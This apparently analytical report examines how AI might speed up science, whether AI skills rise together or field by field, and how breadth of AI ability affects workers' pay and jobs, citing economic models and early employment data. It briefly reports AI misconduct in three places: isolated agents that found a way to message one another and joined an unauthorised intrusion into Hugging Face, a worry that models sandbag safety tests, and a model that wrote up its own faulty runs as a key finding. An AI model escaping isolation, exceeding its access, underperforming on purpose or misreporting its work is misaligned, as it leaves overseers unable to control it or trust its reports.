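So the estimate for computer science is fragile. If people had to keep a tenth of the non-physical work, perhaps to check results, more than half of the 15-fold gain would be lost, while biology would lose only a fifth of its gain. The current-AI scenario is also open to doubt because it relies on a language model's estimates of what AI can do, and the automated judge on the Remote Labor Index was far too generous. Anthropic's team presents all of these results as scenarios that follow from assumptions, not forecasts.

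The calculation also counts researchers' hours, not the time until a result arrives. Suppose the detergent project takes 100 hours in the laboratory and 250 at the desk, and the bacteria need eight weeks to grow through all the rounds of testing. If AI did the desk work, the biologist could run 3.5 projects in the working hours one takes now, provided she had enough incubators. Each project would still take at least eight weeks.

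Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* concentrates on this second measure. If reading the literature and forming hypotheses take up 5% of a project's timeline, doing them 100 times as fast shortens the project by less than 5%. Revising a paper for a journal can take years, and AI does almost nothing to shorten that. Blekhman's measure matters to a patient waiting for a particular drug, but a company with hundreds of possible drugs to test gains from running more projects side by side, even if none finishes sooner.

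### Robots in the laboratory

The three- or fourfold limit in chemistry and biology assumes that people keep doing the physical work at today's pace, but robots in some laboratories already do it much faster. *Infrastructure First* (2026), a paper on robotic science in poorer countries, reviews the early cases. A mobile robot chemist worked for eight days without people running it and carried out 688 experiments, or 86 a day. Adam, a "robot scientist" for biology, could start up to 1,000 experiments a day. A person doing organic synthesis rarely manages more than about ten reactions a day. The comparison slightly favors the robots, because they repeated one kind of experiment with different settings, while a chemist may have to make a different molecule each time.

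In 2026 companies began selling this kind of capacity. Ginkgo Bioworks opened its Cloud Lab in March. A scientist describes an experiment in plain language, and an AI agent quotes a price for running it on the company's automated equipment. Parallel Bio is building a laboratory where robots will handle liquids and collect data around the clock, while biologists design the experiments. Such services are still at an early stage. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* describes both companies and cites a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders, in which 54% saw AI delivering value in regulatory submissions and reporting, 13% in automating workflows and experiments, and only 1% in the wet lab, where people handle liquids and living cells.

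How much robots could add depends on which experiments they can run. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) expects fields to speed up at different rates, depending on how well each can turn its experiments into services that software can order. If robots halved the physical work that people do in biology, the 3.5-fold gain would become sevenfold. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) asked biomedical researchers to consider speedups of about 100 times for mainly cognitive tasks and 25 times for mainly physical ones. At those speeds the detergent project would take about 1/54 as much working time, though robots could not make bacteria grow 25 times as fast.

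Better predictions could reduce the need for laboratory work, even without robots. Biologists used to need months or years of laboratory work to find the shape of a single protein. AlphaFold 2, a specialised AI from Google DeepMind, predicts many shapes accurately enough that researchers can skip that work, and its developers shared a Nobel Prize for it. The relevant human benchmark for this task was an experiment, because nobody could reliably work out a protein's shape without one.

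The same could happen with the detergent. If one in 20 suggested enzymes works, the biologist has to test 20 on average to find a good one. If a better model raised that to one in five, she would need five tests, and her laboratory work would fall by three quarters. With the desk work automated as well, her output would be 14 times today's, nearly as large an increase as in computer science. But such a model needs many test results to learn from, and those come from laboratories.

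About 40% of the scientists Jones and his co-authors surveyed expected AI to conduct entire research projects without human direction by 2030. They all used AI actively, so they were probably more optimistic than scientists in general, but most worked in the life and health sciences and knew what an experiment involves. To develop a detergent enzyme, for example, the AI would have to choose which versions to make, order the tests from a service like Ginkgo's, notice when a batch of bacteria had died, and decide whether to pay for another.

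## Whether AI skills rise together or field by field

Running the detergent project alone would take many different skills, from writing code to spending money sensibly. If one general ability drives these skills, AI will reach parity with people at most of them at about the same time, and workers will have few other fields to move to. If AI companies have to build each skill separately, AI will reach parity in some fields years before others. Whether skills rise together also matters for the claim that parity in coding and AI research would be enough, which Hanson disputes because he thinks gains there would not carry over to most other jobs.

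AI is now strong at some tasks and weak at others that look similar, a pattern researchers call jaggedness. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than the typical person, yet it completed only 20.8% of the freelance projects on the Remote Labor Index to a professional standard. People disagree about whether such gaps will close as models improve.

### One score for many tests

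In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and suggested that a single general intelligence explained this. One common factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the differences in people's scores.

AI models show a similar pattern. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank the same models, using a correlation that is 1 when two benchmarks give the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median across pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs of the same kind, such as two maths tests, and still 0.68 for pairs of different kinds. Because of this agreement, Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method, which puts model ability and test difficulty on one scale, so that doing well on a harder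 test earns a higher score.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that one weighted average, with similar positive weights on every test, captured about half of the variation in AI models' scores. A second, much weaker pattern separated models that were good at operating computers but poor at vision and advanced maths from models with the opposite strengths. The five models that fitted this pattern best were all Anthropic's. Researchers disagree about how many factors underlie the scores. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one 2023 analysis found a single general factor, while another found three, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

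The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because AI improves at nearly everything over time. Suppose companies release two models a year for four years. Each new pair beats all the older models at both coding and drawing, but within each pair, the model that is better at coding is worse at drawing. The rank correlation between the coding and drawing tests is still about 0.90. Epoch AI warns of the same problem in its own data, where one benchmark's results cover models from 2019 to 2025.

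Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce almost identical scores. In the "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them, so companies pay to improve each one. AI could still reach broad parity in the contingent world, but only if companies kept paying, and parity would presumably come later in fields too small to repay the cost. For example, a company might never pay for the skills that only picture-book illustrators need.

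The researcher saw the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models had not become exceptional at advanced maths without extra investment. That weakness has since disappeared. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. But the improvement may have come from a gain in general ability or from investment specifically in maths.

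### Thousands of ordinary text tasks

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on everyday work instead of exam questions. The team, from MIT FutureTech, took 6,648 tasks from the US Labor Department's list of what each occupation does and wrote up to two examples of each. Five models from a pool of 41 attempted each example. People with experience of the work then gave the results more than 60,000 grades from 1 to 9, based on how a manager would see them. A 7 meant the result was usable without edits, an 8 that it matched an average worker's, and a 9 that it was better.

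Across all the models, 60% of the output was usable as it stood, 49.7% was at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% was better. Thompson puts the usable share at about two-thirds for the most capable models. The usable share was fairly even across fields. It was lowest in legal work, at 49.8%, and highest in installation, maintenance and repair, at 69.0%, though the study covered only the text-based part of such jobs. Computing and mathematics had a share of 55.6%, slightly below management.

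Newer models were better than older ones by similar amounts in nearly every group of occupations, and on both short and long tasks. On tasks that take people an hour and a half, the best models produced usable work about 60% of the time in mid-2024 and just over 70% of the time in the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues call this pattern a "rising tide". They contrast it with "crashing waves", in which AI quickly goes from nearly always failing at a group of tasks to nearly always succeeding. If the trend continued, AI would produce usable work 88% to 97% of the time on most of the tasks by 2030. The researchers treat that as an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow.

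Even if a single general ability improves AI's skills at the same rate in every field, AI may reach parity with humans in some fields sooner than in others. A rise in the success rate from 60% to 70% over five quarters multiplies the odds of success by about 1.4 a year. The odds for maintenance work are about 2.2 times those for legal work, so if that gap persisted, legal work would reach any given success rate a little over two years later at that pace.

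The evenness may also come partly from the choice of tasks. Mertens and colleagues used GPT-4 to drop any task on which a language model would save less than 10% of the time. Each remaining task came with all the information it needed, and the models had to answer in no more than 700 words. A lawyer's memo and a mechanic's report have a lot in common under those conditions, so AI's improvement at both is weak evidence about whether it will improve equally at drawing, video or running a project for a month.

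### Learning unfamiliar games

A general ability should be easiest to see on tasks for which nobody has prepared the model. The ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 as such a test, using turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The foundation set a human baseline with about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles. People can solve every game, and the score takes into account how many moves a player needs.

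The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% when the test came out in March 2026, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8%. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September and GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3% in November. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 81.2%, according to Faisal.

All of these scores come from the standard setup, in which a model starts each move with only the notes it saved. In an adapted setup that also preserves the model's reasoning between moves, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon gained even more, rising from 49.8% to 97.5%. The standard setup is better for comparing companies' models with one another, but the adapted one seems fairer for comparing AI with people, who don't forget their reasoning after every move.

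ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, on the adapted setup, needed fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to still need fewer moves than AI even after AI could finish the games.

This is the strongest evidence for a general ability, because the scores come from games outside the public set. But the foundation also published 25 games, and companies could have trained their models on thousands of imitations of them. The scores alone are not enough to tell whether they did. Unlike most jobs, the games also have fixed rules and a definite goal. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. In *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, Gary Marcus accuses people of the fallacy of composition, assuming that what is true of a part is true of the whole, when they draw sweeping conclusions from Astra's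 feats.

### Scoring abilities one at a time

Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built up over a century by working out which test results go together in people. Each broad ability divides into narrower ones with their own tests. General knowledge, for example, is worth ten points, two each for common sense, science, social science, history and culture. Hendrycks and colleagues scored two models:

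| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

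Reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning and auditory processing account for 23 of the 30 points gained, and three abilities did not improve at all. This is hard to explain if a single ability improves all the others. The most striking gap is the score of zero for storing long-term memories. This skill includes remembering a correction and applying it later without a reminder, just as an illustrator told in January that an author dislikes green still remembers it in March.

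These scores are out of date, and current models would probably do better, at least at reasoning. The total also lets full marks in mathematics make up for a zero in memory, which an employer might not accept.

Google DeepMind's 2026 framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, scores ten faculties separately and doesn't combine them into a total. The faculties include attention, social cognition and metacognition, which is the ability to monitor one's own thinking. DeepMind proposes giving the same unpublished tests to AI and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The score for each faculty is the percentage of people the AI outperforms. DeepMind expects an AI with a serious weakness in even one faculty to fail at some real tasks that most people can do. The paper illustrates the method only with invented systems, partly because good tests of learning, attention,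 metacognition and social cognition don't exist yet.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, rates AI on nine scales with five levels each. It put the best language models of the GPT-4o era at about level 3 for language and GPT-4o at level 2 for social interaction. All three schemes can show that a model is stronger in some areas than others, but researchers have to score successive models to find out whether abilities rise together, as Hendrycks and colleagues did.

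### Human hours and AI difficulty

Time horizons are based on the idea that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. This holds well for METR's programming tasks. Mertens and colleagues at MIT estimate that a model that succeeds 60% of the time on METR's tasks would succeed about 34% of the time on tasks ten times as long. On the team's own tasks, the same increase in length would lower the rate only to about 53%.

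The Center for AI Safety grouped the projects in the Remote Labor Index by how long freelancers had taken to complete them. The success rates of three models stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. The Center concluded that time horizons don't suit such varied work, since models finished some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours, but failed at some jobs that a skilled person does quickly. The evidence is thin, because even the best of the three models had succeeded on only about 38 of 240 projects, too few to rule out a modest trend.

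Without a common scale of difficulty across fields, a forecast that AI will soon handle month-long projects because it can now handle day-long ones may be right for programming but wrong for architecture.

### Whether checkability explains the unevenness

Mertens and colleagues tried to explain why their slope was much flatter than METR's. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks hardly changed the result, and the human times in the MIT data would have to be wrong by a typical factor of 5.5 to explain the difference. They think a more important reason may be that METR's tasks mostly have a definite right answer, unlike ordinary office work.

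A definite right answer also makes training easier, because a company can reward successful attempts automatically, whereas a person has to grade each essay. If this explains why AI skills are uneven, AI should improve fastest on tasks where a computer can check the result.

Several results fit the idea that AI does better on tasks that software can grade. AI has made some of its most impressive advances in mathematics, where software can check every step of a formal proof. The ARC-AGI-3 games report when a player has won, and scores rose from almost nothing in eight months. Models did badly when METR asked them to design useful tests of AI, a task no program can grade.

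The MIT study fits less well. Few of its tasks have an automatic check, yet newer models improved by similar amounts in nearly every group of occupations. AI also out-persuaded professional canvassers and imitated famous novelists, although there is no automatic test of good prose. Code is easy to test, but OpenAI's agents succeeded only 25% of the time at writing code that serves models, because passing the tests was only part of the job.

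Companies could try to make work in other fields checkable by having AI grade it. But a company that trained on verdicts as generous as those of the Center for AI Safety's automated judge could end up with a model whose work the judge approves but clients find disappointing.

Programming is a poor test of the explanation because it has automatic checks, a huge number of examples and close attention from AI companies, whose own staff write code. Prose has plenty of examples but no automatic check, and AI writes good short passages but is bad at cutting a long draft. This suggests that examples alone can make AI competent and that checks help it go further. The ARC-AGI-3 games, which have automatic scoring and few existing examples, also support this, but only if companies trained on similar games.

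### What the next year could show

The newest releases give mixed evidence. GPT-6.2 Astra improved on GDPval v2, which covers several kinds of office work, as we would expect if AI had a general ability. But IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI had trained the model to follow the templates that professionals supply for slides and spreadsheets. According to OpenAI, the model's pass rate on a test of legal assignments was more than twice that of Claude Fable 5.2, which beats it on the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that it was the first model OpenAI released to reach the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, while its scores on some biology tests slipped. He worries that models may deliberately underperform on such tests, so the slip is weak evidence.

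ARC-AGI-4, which the foundation plans to launch in early 2027, should be more informative. Its tasks will require new ideas instead of known ones. The most useful scores will come from models that companies finished training before the launch, since nobody could have prepared them for it. High scores from these models would be evidence of a general ability. If scores started near zero and rose sharply once companies had examples to train on, that would suggest companies train models in specific skills as needed.

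On the Remote Labor Index, the scores by field will matter more for this question than the total. If a single ability drives progress in every field, the next large gain should include video, architecture and 3D design, where agents have been weakest. If skills are separate and improve first where work is easiest to check, most of the gain should come from data analysis and web apps, with little change in the visual fields.

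Epoch AI could also recalculate its correlations using only models released within a few months of each other, which would remove the effect of time. Correlations still near 0.7 would be evidence for a general ability, though they might also arise because richer companies spend more on every field. If the correlations fell to near zero, a model's lead in one field would barely predict how well it does in the others.

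## How the breadth of parity changes competition with human workers

If AI skills rise together, an illustrator who loses her work to AI may find that AI can also do whatever she tries next. Breadth also matters for three other reasons. Many products need several kinds of work, and one poor part can spoil the whole. Employers hire teams, whose members make up for one another's weaknesses. A firm can hand AI several steps in a row more cheaply than the same steps scattered through a job.

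### Where displaced workers can go

Suppose 600 people work in six fields, 100 in each, and customers spend $10 million a year on each field, so everyone earns $100,000. AI then takes over one field, and its 100 workers spread evenly across the other five. Each of those fields now has 120 people sharing $10 million, so pay falls to about $83,000, even in fields where AI is no use. If AI takes over two fields, pay falls to about $67,000. If it takes over five, all 600 people work in the last field and earn less than $17,000 each.

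In this example, customers keep what AI saves them. If they instead spent it all on the remaining fields, those fields would still take in $60 million in total, and pay would stay at $100,000 until the last one closed. Real customers would probably spend some of it. Either way, losing one or two fields hurts workers as a group much less than losing the last few.

People who change occupations are also rarely as good at their second job as at their first. Infobae's *Todos seremos jefes de agentes de IA* (2026), a Spanish-language column, describes a Google DeepMind test of 100 people in six areas, from mathematics to economics. A person's score in one area did not predict her scores in the others well. If work is like that, an illustrator who turns to writing will usually be an ordinary writer on ordinary pay, even if the field isn't crowded. The result is hard to reconcile with the common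 factor that psychologists since Spearman have found in test scores. One test of 100 people can't overturn that finding, though scores in a subject like economics depend a good deal on what people studied.

Even if AI matched people at all cognitive work, physical jobs would remain, and so would the "relational" jobs that Imas described to Patel, in which customers want a person. But crowding could lower pay in these jobs too. If enough office workers retrained as electricians, electricians' pay would fall even if no machine could wire a house. In the fields AI had matched, people could still find work, but they would earn no more than the cost of the computing needed to replace them, as in Restrepo's model.

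### Weak links

A museum exhibit on how medicines work needs programming, illustration, video, writing, chemistry and biology. Suppose an AI scores 9 in five of these and 1 in the sixth. Its ordinary average is 7.7, which is far too generous if the sixth is chemistry and the exhibit gets the chemistry wrong. Economists often use the harmonic mean for products like this, because one low score drags it down much further. It is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals:

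6 ÷ (5/9 + 1/1) = 3.86.

Raising the AI's scores in its five strong fields tenfold, from 9 to 90 each, raises the result only to 5.68. Raising its chemistry score from 1 to 2 has the same effect. Raising the chemistry score to 9 gives a result of 9, which progress in the other five fields could never achieve, because the result stays below 6 as long as the chemistry score is 1.

A firm that wants AI to make the whole exhibit should therefore care much more about breadth than depth, but a chemist would prefer depth. If she scores 9 in chemistry and takes over that part from an AI that scores 9 in the other fields, she raises the exhibit's score from 3.86 to 9, a gain of 5.1. If the AI scores 90 in the other fields, she raises it from 5.68 to 36, a gain of 30.3. Progress in the other fields therefore makes her contribution about six times as large, but she adds nothing once the AI also scores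 9 in chemistry.

The harmonic mean is an assumption about how a product's parts fit together, and it doesn't suit every product. If the AI's weak field were video, the museum could leave out the film.

*The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which machines attempt problems and pass the ones they can't solve to people. A person's pay depends on how often she can help when a machine gets stuck. Suppose each problem has a coding part and a design part. AI can handle 80% of the coding parts and 30% of the design parts, and a person can handle 40% and 60%. If the difficulty of one part doesn't depend on the difficulty of the other, AI alone solves 24 problems in 100. A person who can add her design to the AI's code raises the total to 48, so she helps solve 24 of the 76 problems that AI can't solve alone, or about 32%.

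If AI improves from 80% to 90% at coding, its strong field, a human worker fixes 37% of the failures. If it instead improves from 30% to 50% at design, its weak field, she fixes only 13%. In the model, AI's progress in its strong field always raises workers' pay, while progress in its weak field always lowers pay if people and machines can combine partial solutions as in this example.

If a person and an AI can exchange only finished solutions, progress in the AI's weak field can raise her pay. She can then help only with problems she can solve entirely by herself. If the weak field is design, an AI that improves at it no longer needs help with some of these problems, but it also no longer needs help with some whose code was always beyond her. If enough of the problems she couldn't solve disappear, her help is useful more often. In most cognitive work, people and AI seem closer to being able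 to exchange unfinished work, since an editor can fix a paragraph in an AI's draft and a programmer can replace one function. Generated pictures can be closer to finished-only exchange, because an illustrator who gets a flat image without layers may have to redraw it from scratch.

### Teams of specialists

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, models competition between whole firms instead of between one person and one AI. It separates competence, which is skill at particular tasks, from coordination, which is the ability to work productively with others in a larger organisation. In *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* (2026), an essay for the DeepMind Institute, the same researchers argue that tests of a single AI working alone are too narrow because they don't measure coordination.

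Their worked example is an economy of 14 people. Six coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and six writers score the reverse. Two coordinators score 1 at both tasks but are good at helping others work together. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average scores on the two tasks. A coder working alone has a competence of only 1.8 because of her low writing score. A firm with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 on each task, so its competence is 5. Output per person is nearly three times as high, although nobody's skills have improved.

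Coordination determines how large a firm can usefully grow. Larger firms can divide up the work more finely, but people spend more time in meetings and details get lost between them. In the example,

best firm size = 1.75 ÷ (1 − average coordination) − 1.

The specialists score 0.75 for coordination, so a firm of specialists produces the most per member when it has six members. Adding one coordinator, with a score of 0.97, raises the best size to seven. Once average coordination is above 1, a larger firm always produces more per member, so there is no best size.

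Imas and colleagues measure pay in multiples of the cost of running one copy of an AI. Without AI, the specialists earn 4.15, the coordinators earn 2.41, and anyone who doesn't work for a firm gets 0.25. The researchers then add AI at four levels of ability, which they call regimes.

| Regime | What defines it | AI's task skill and coordination in the example | Specialists' pay | Coordinators' pay | People out of work |
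|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | At least as good as the average person working alone, but not better than the best person at every task, with coordination below 1 | 1.69 and 0.78 | 2.90 | 1.30 | None |
| Supercompetent AI | Better than everyone at every task, with coordination no higher than 1 | 12 and 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.48 | None |
| Supercooperative AI | Coordination above 1, but not better than the best person at every task | 1.69 and 1.60 | 0.41 | 0.25 | About one coordinator |
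| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Better than everyone at every task and at coordination, which is above 1 | 12 and 1.05 | 0.27 | 0.25 | Both coordinators |

Minimal AGI puts no one out of work, because human teams produce nearly three times as much per member as teams of AI copies. But firms can rent as many copies as they like, and AI teams can sell a unit of output for 0.20, down from the earlier price of 0.30. Human teams have to match that price, so specialists' pay falls by 30%. Imas therefore expects AI to affect wages before it affects employment. The size of the pay cut depends entirely on the price of computing. If computing cost half as much, pay would fall by another half, to 1.45. If it cost 50% more, AI-only firms couldn't cover their costs, and specialists could go back to earning at least 4.13 in teams of their own.

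Supercompetent AI reverses the ranking of specialists and coordinators. Specialists now compete with an AI that beats them at both tasks, and their pay drops by more than 90% from its level without AI. Coordinators join the AI firms, where they help every AI copy around them produce more. Their own pay still falls by 80%, so they gain only relative to the specialists, although 新智元's *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026), a Chinese news report, presents this as a comeback for them. Microsoft already seems to want more people in this role. According to Infobae, Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella offered voluntary departures to 60,000 employees because he wanted those who stayed to direct agents.

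Once AI's coordination exceeds 1, a single giant AI firm takes over any market large enough to absorb its output. Human workers remain competitive in small markets, where a giant firm can't sell enough to benefit from its advantage.

### How all the specialists can lose their jobs at once

Specialists keep their jobs in all four regimes partly because they will accept almost any pay above 0.25. Imas and colleagues also test a minimum acceptable pay of 1, to represent workers who have better options than working for less.

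In one model, AI's skill is fixed at 4 for both tasks, below the 5 that a balanced human team achieves, while its coordination slowly rises from 0.80. At first, all 12 human specialists have work. When coordination reaches about 0.852, AI teams of 11 become cheaper than human teams of six, and all 12 specialists lose their jobs at once. AI hasn't improved at coding or writing, so a test of individual skills would show nothing unusual when this happened.

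Job losses are gradual when people and AI work in the same firm. In a second run, where AI's coordination stays at 0.96 and its task skill rises from 3, one mixed firm cuts its specialists from 4.6 to none as skill approaches 3.3.

Sudden displacement depends on all the human teams being equally good. By the paper's equations, a team 10% less competent than the others would lose its place when AI's coordination reached about 0.81, and a team 10% more competent would last until about 0.89. Teams of differing competence would therefore be displaced one after another, though this could happen within a short time if AI's coordination improved quickly.

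### Testing the assumptions

Imas and colleagues stress that their results follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. Several of the results would change considerably under different assumptions.

Human teams beat AI at the minimal AGI stage because the paper's model has only one type of AI, whose copies all share the same weaknesses. People gain from working with someone who is strong where they are weak. In the test of 100 people, complementary pairs did 32% better than random ones. If firms could rent one AI with a coder's skills and another with a writer's, the two would combine as people do, with a competence of 5. By the model's equations, specialists' earnings would then fall from 2.90 to about 0.94, slightly less than the cost of running a copy of the AI.

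The online post *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right* supports the assumption of a single type, arguing that the best models lead at nearly all tasks at once and that specialised models are rare. That seems broadly right, but the leading models have somewhat different strengths. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 led on freelance projects, but GPT-6.2 Astra beat it on legal assignments. Firms can also create specialists by fine-tuning. In an experiment described in the Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, AI agents bid virtual money for the chance to act and gradually developed specialised roles. But a role doesn't supply knowledge that the underlying model lacks, so this is weaker evidence against a single type than models with different strengths would be.

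The model also holds human skills fixed. If each specialist trained her weaker skill from 1 to 3, her pay alongside minimal AGI would be about 3.5, nearly halfway back to 4.15. Alongside supercompetent AI, the same training would lift her pay only from 0.39 to about 0.47. Retraining therefore raises pay much more before AI passes the best people than afterwards.

The assumption about coordination has the most evidence, which suggests AI is still poor at coordinating. Imas and colleagues cite an estimate that a team's output grows with the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so doubling the agents adds only 40% to 60%. Human specialists score 0.75 on the paper's scale. The estimate ignores the value of finishing sooner, which is often the reason for using many agents. In other studies the paper cites, groups of agents failed at 41% to 87% of tasks, and adding agents lowered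 performance on step-by-step planning by 39% to 70%.

Skillprint's *Which AI Collaborates Best with Humans?* (2026), a press release from a company that sells such evaluations, reports a similar result. In a game in which a virtual rope ties the players together, human teams won 84% of the time (21 of 25 games) and AI teams 14%. The human sample is small, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance. The AI teams also did worse as they grew from two agents to four.

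One incident in the paper supports a less reassuring reading. During cybersecurity tests in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages and sent about 70,000 of them. About 700 agents then took part in an unauthorised intrusion into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Imas and colleagues count this as a breakdown because the agents were not doing their assigned work, but it also involved a large group of agents cooperating without a manager. The main problem may be that agents don't reliably cooperate on assigned work, rather than that they are unable to cooperate.

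### Steps that sit side by side

A firm may give AI a step that people do better, because AI already does the steps on either side. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a data scientist who defines a business question, finds the data, builds the analysis, drafts a report and presents it. If AI does several of these steps in a row, which the paper calls a chain, she checks only the last one.

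Suppose a worker takes 12 minutes to check each piece of AI work, and each failure requires another attempt and another check. AI gets the data and the draft report each right 95% of the time, but the analysis only 70% of the time. She can do the analysis herself in 15 minutes. If she considers the analysis alone, she should do it herself, because checking AI's attempts would take her an average of 12 ÷ 0.7, or about 17 minutes.

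If she does the analysis, however, she has to check the data before it and the report after it. Each check takes about 12.6 minutes, so the three steps take her 40 minutes. If AI does all three, the chain succeeds 63% of the time and she spends 12 ÷ 0.63, or about 19 minutes. The firm therefore gives the analysis to AI even though she is better at it, contrary to what comparative advantage would suggest.

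On these numbers, the chain becomes worthwhile once AI gets the analysis right a third of the time. Improvements in its analysis have no effect until that point, when the step leaves her job completely. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the effects of better AI can arrive in jumps, as firms switch to a different arrangement of the work.

The argument assumes that checking the report is enough to catch a mistake in the analysis. If a proper check took more than about 25 minutes, she would keep the analysis for herself. Epoch AI's experience with GPT-6 Astra, which wrote up its own faulty runs as a key finding, suggests that a check might often take longer than that.

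The number of steps AI can do is a poor guide to how much of a job it will take over, because it also matters whether those steps are consecutive. Three AI steps in a row, each 95% reliable, need one check and about 14 minutes of the worker's time. The same three steps with human work between them need three checks and about 38 minutes. Each gap that AI fills saves both the human work in that gap and a check.

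Demirer and colleagues looked for this pattern in data on which work tasks people give to Claude. When similar steps appeared in different workflows, AI was more likely to do a step if it also did the neighbouring ones. Workflows whose AI-suitable steps were scattered used AI for a smaller share of their steps than workflows with the same share of suitable steps grouped together. For most occupations, the researchers used a language model to infer the order of the tasks, but the results also held in a set of business processes whose order practitioners had written down. These correlations suggest that a step's position in a workflow matters, though neighbouring steps might instead share some other feature that makes them easy to hand over to AI.

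### When breadth matters more than depth

Breadth of AI ability matters more than depth both when workers can move to other occupations and when a product is only as good as its weakest part. Becoming ten times better at coding doesn't stop an illustrator from moving into writing, and it doesn't fix an exhibit with bad chemistry. Breadth also matters when a job is a chain of steps, but only breadth within that job. A data scientist is at risk when AI becomes passable at the steps between the ones it already does, while its progress in video doesn't affect her.

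Teams are harder to classify, because AI is equally good at both tasks in all four regimes. The paper's equations also apply to an AI with uneven skills. In the table below, AI coordinates as well as the average person, and firms can rent as many copies as they want.

| AI's score at coding and writing | Coders' pay | Writers' pay |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.15 | 4.15 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.93 | 8.0 |
| 90 and 1 | 0.92 | 8.8 |
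| 9 and 9 | About 0.5 | About 0.5 |

An AI that matches the best coders but can barely write badly hurts coders, but it nearly doubles writers' pay because every AI firm now needs their writing. The 12 specialists together earn slightly more than before. Making the AI ten times better at coding hardly changes these results, while making it as good at writing as at coding cuts everyone's pay by almost 90%.

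So breadth determines whether people lose as a group or only some of them do. It has less effect on whether human firms survive. In the sudden case, AI displaced every specialist because it coordinated better, even though its skill at both tasks stayed the same. The narrow AI does less harm than the table suggests if coders can learn to write, because they could then share the writers' gains. If AI writes as well as it codes, coders have no other task to retrain for.

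## What hiring, pay and prices show so far

Most employers have barely begun to use AI, although models of competing firms and teams assume that they can rent as much of it as they like and reorganise around it. According to Census Bureau figures in IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026), 25% of American businesses use AI. The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms, according to UA.News' *Банк Goldman Sachs оцінив перевищення тренду зайнятості на дата-центрах у 319 тис* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. Gallup found that 16% of American employees used AI every day in August 2026, and that nearly half used it less than a few times a year or never. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, a share that had not grown.

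An OECD survey of nearly 70,000 adults in 62 countries found that fewer than 10% use generative AI for work every day, according to Nairametrics' *AI use at work remains below 10% despite global adoption surge* (2026). This figure is lower than Gallup's partly because the OECD also counts adults without jobs.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Payroll records give the best evidence on jobs. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month up to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work language models could affect. Software development and customer service are highly exposed.

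They found no sign of general job losses. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment in their sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed group. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

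A large effect on this age group barely changes total employment in the sample. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in November 2022. A gap of 21 percentage points for that 57% equals about 12% of the age group's jobs, or at most 1.2% of all jobs in the sample.

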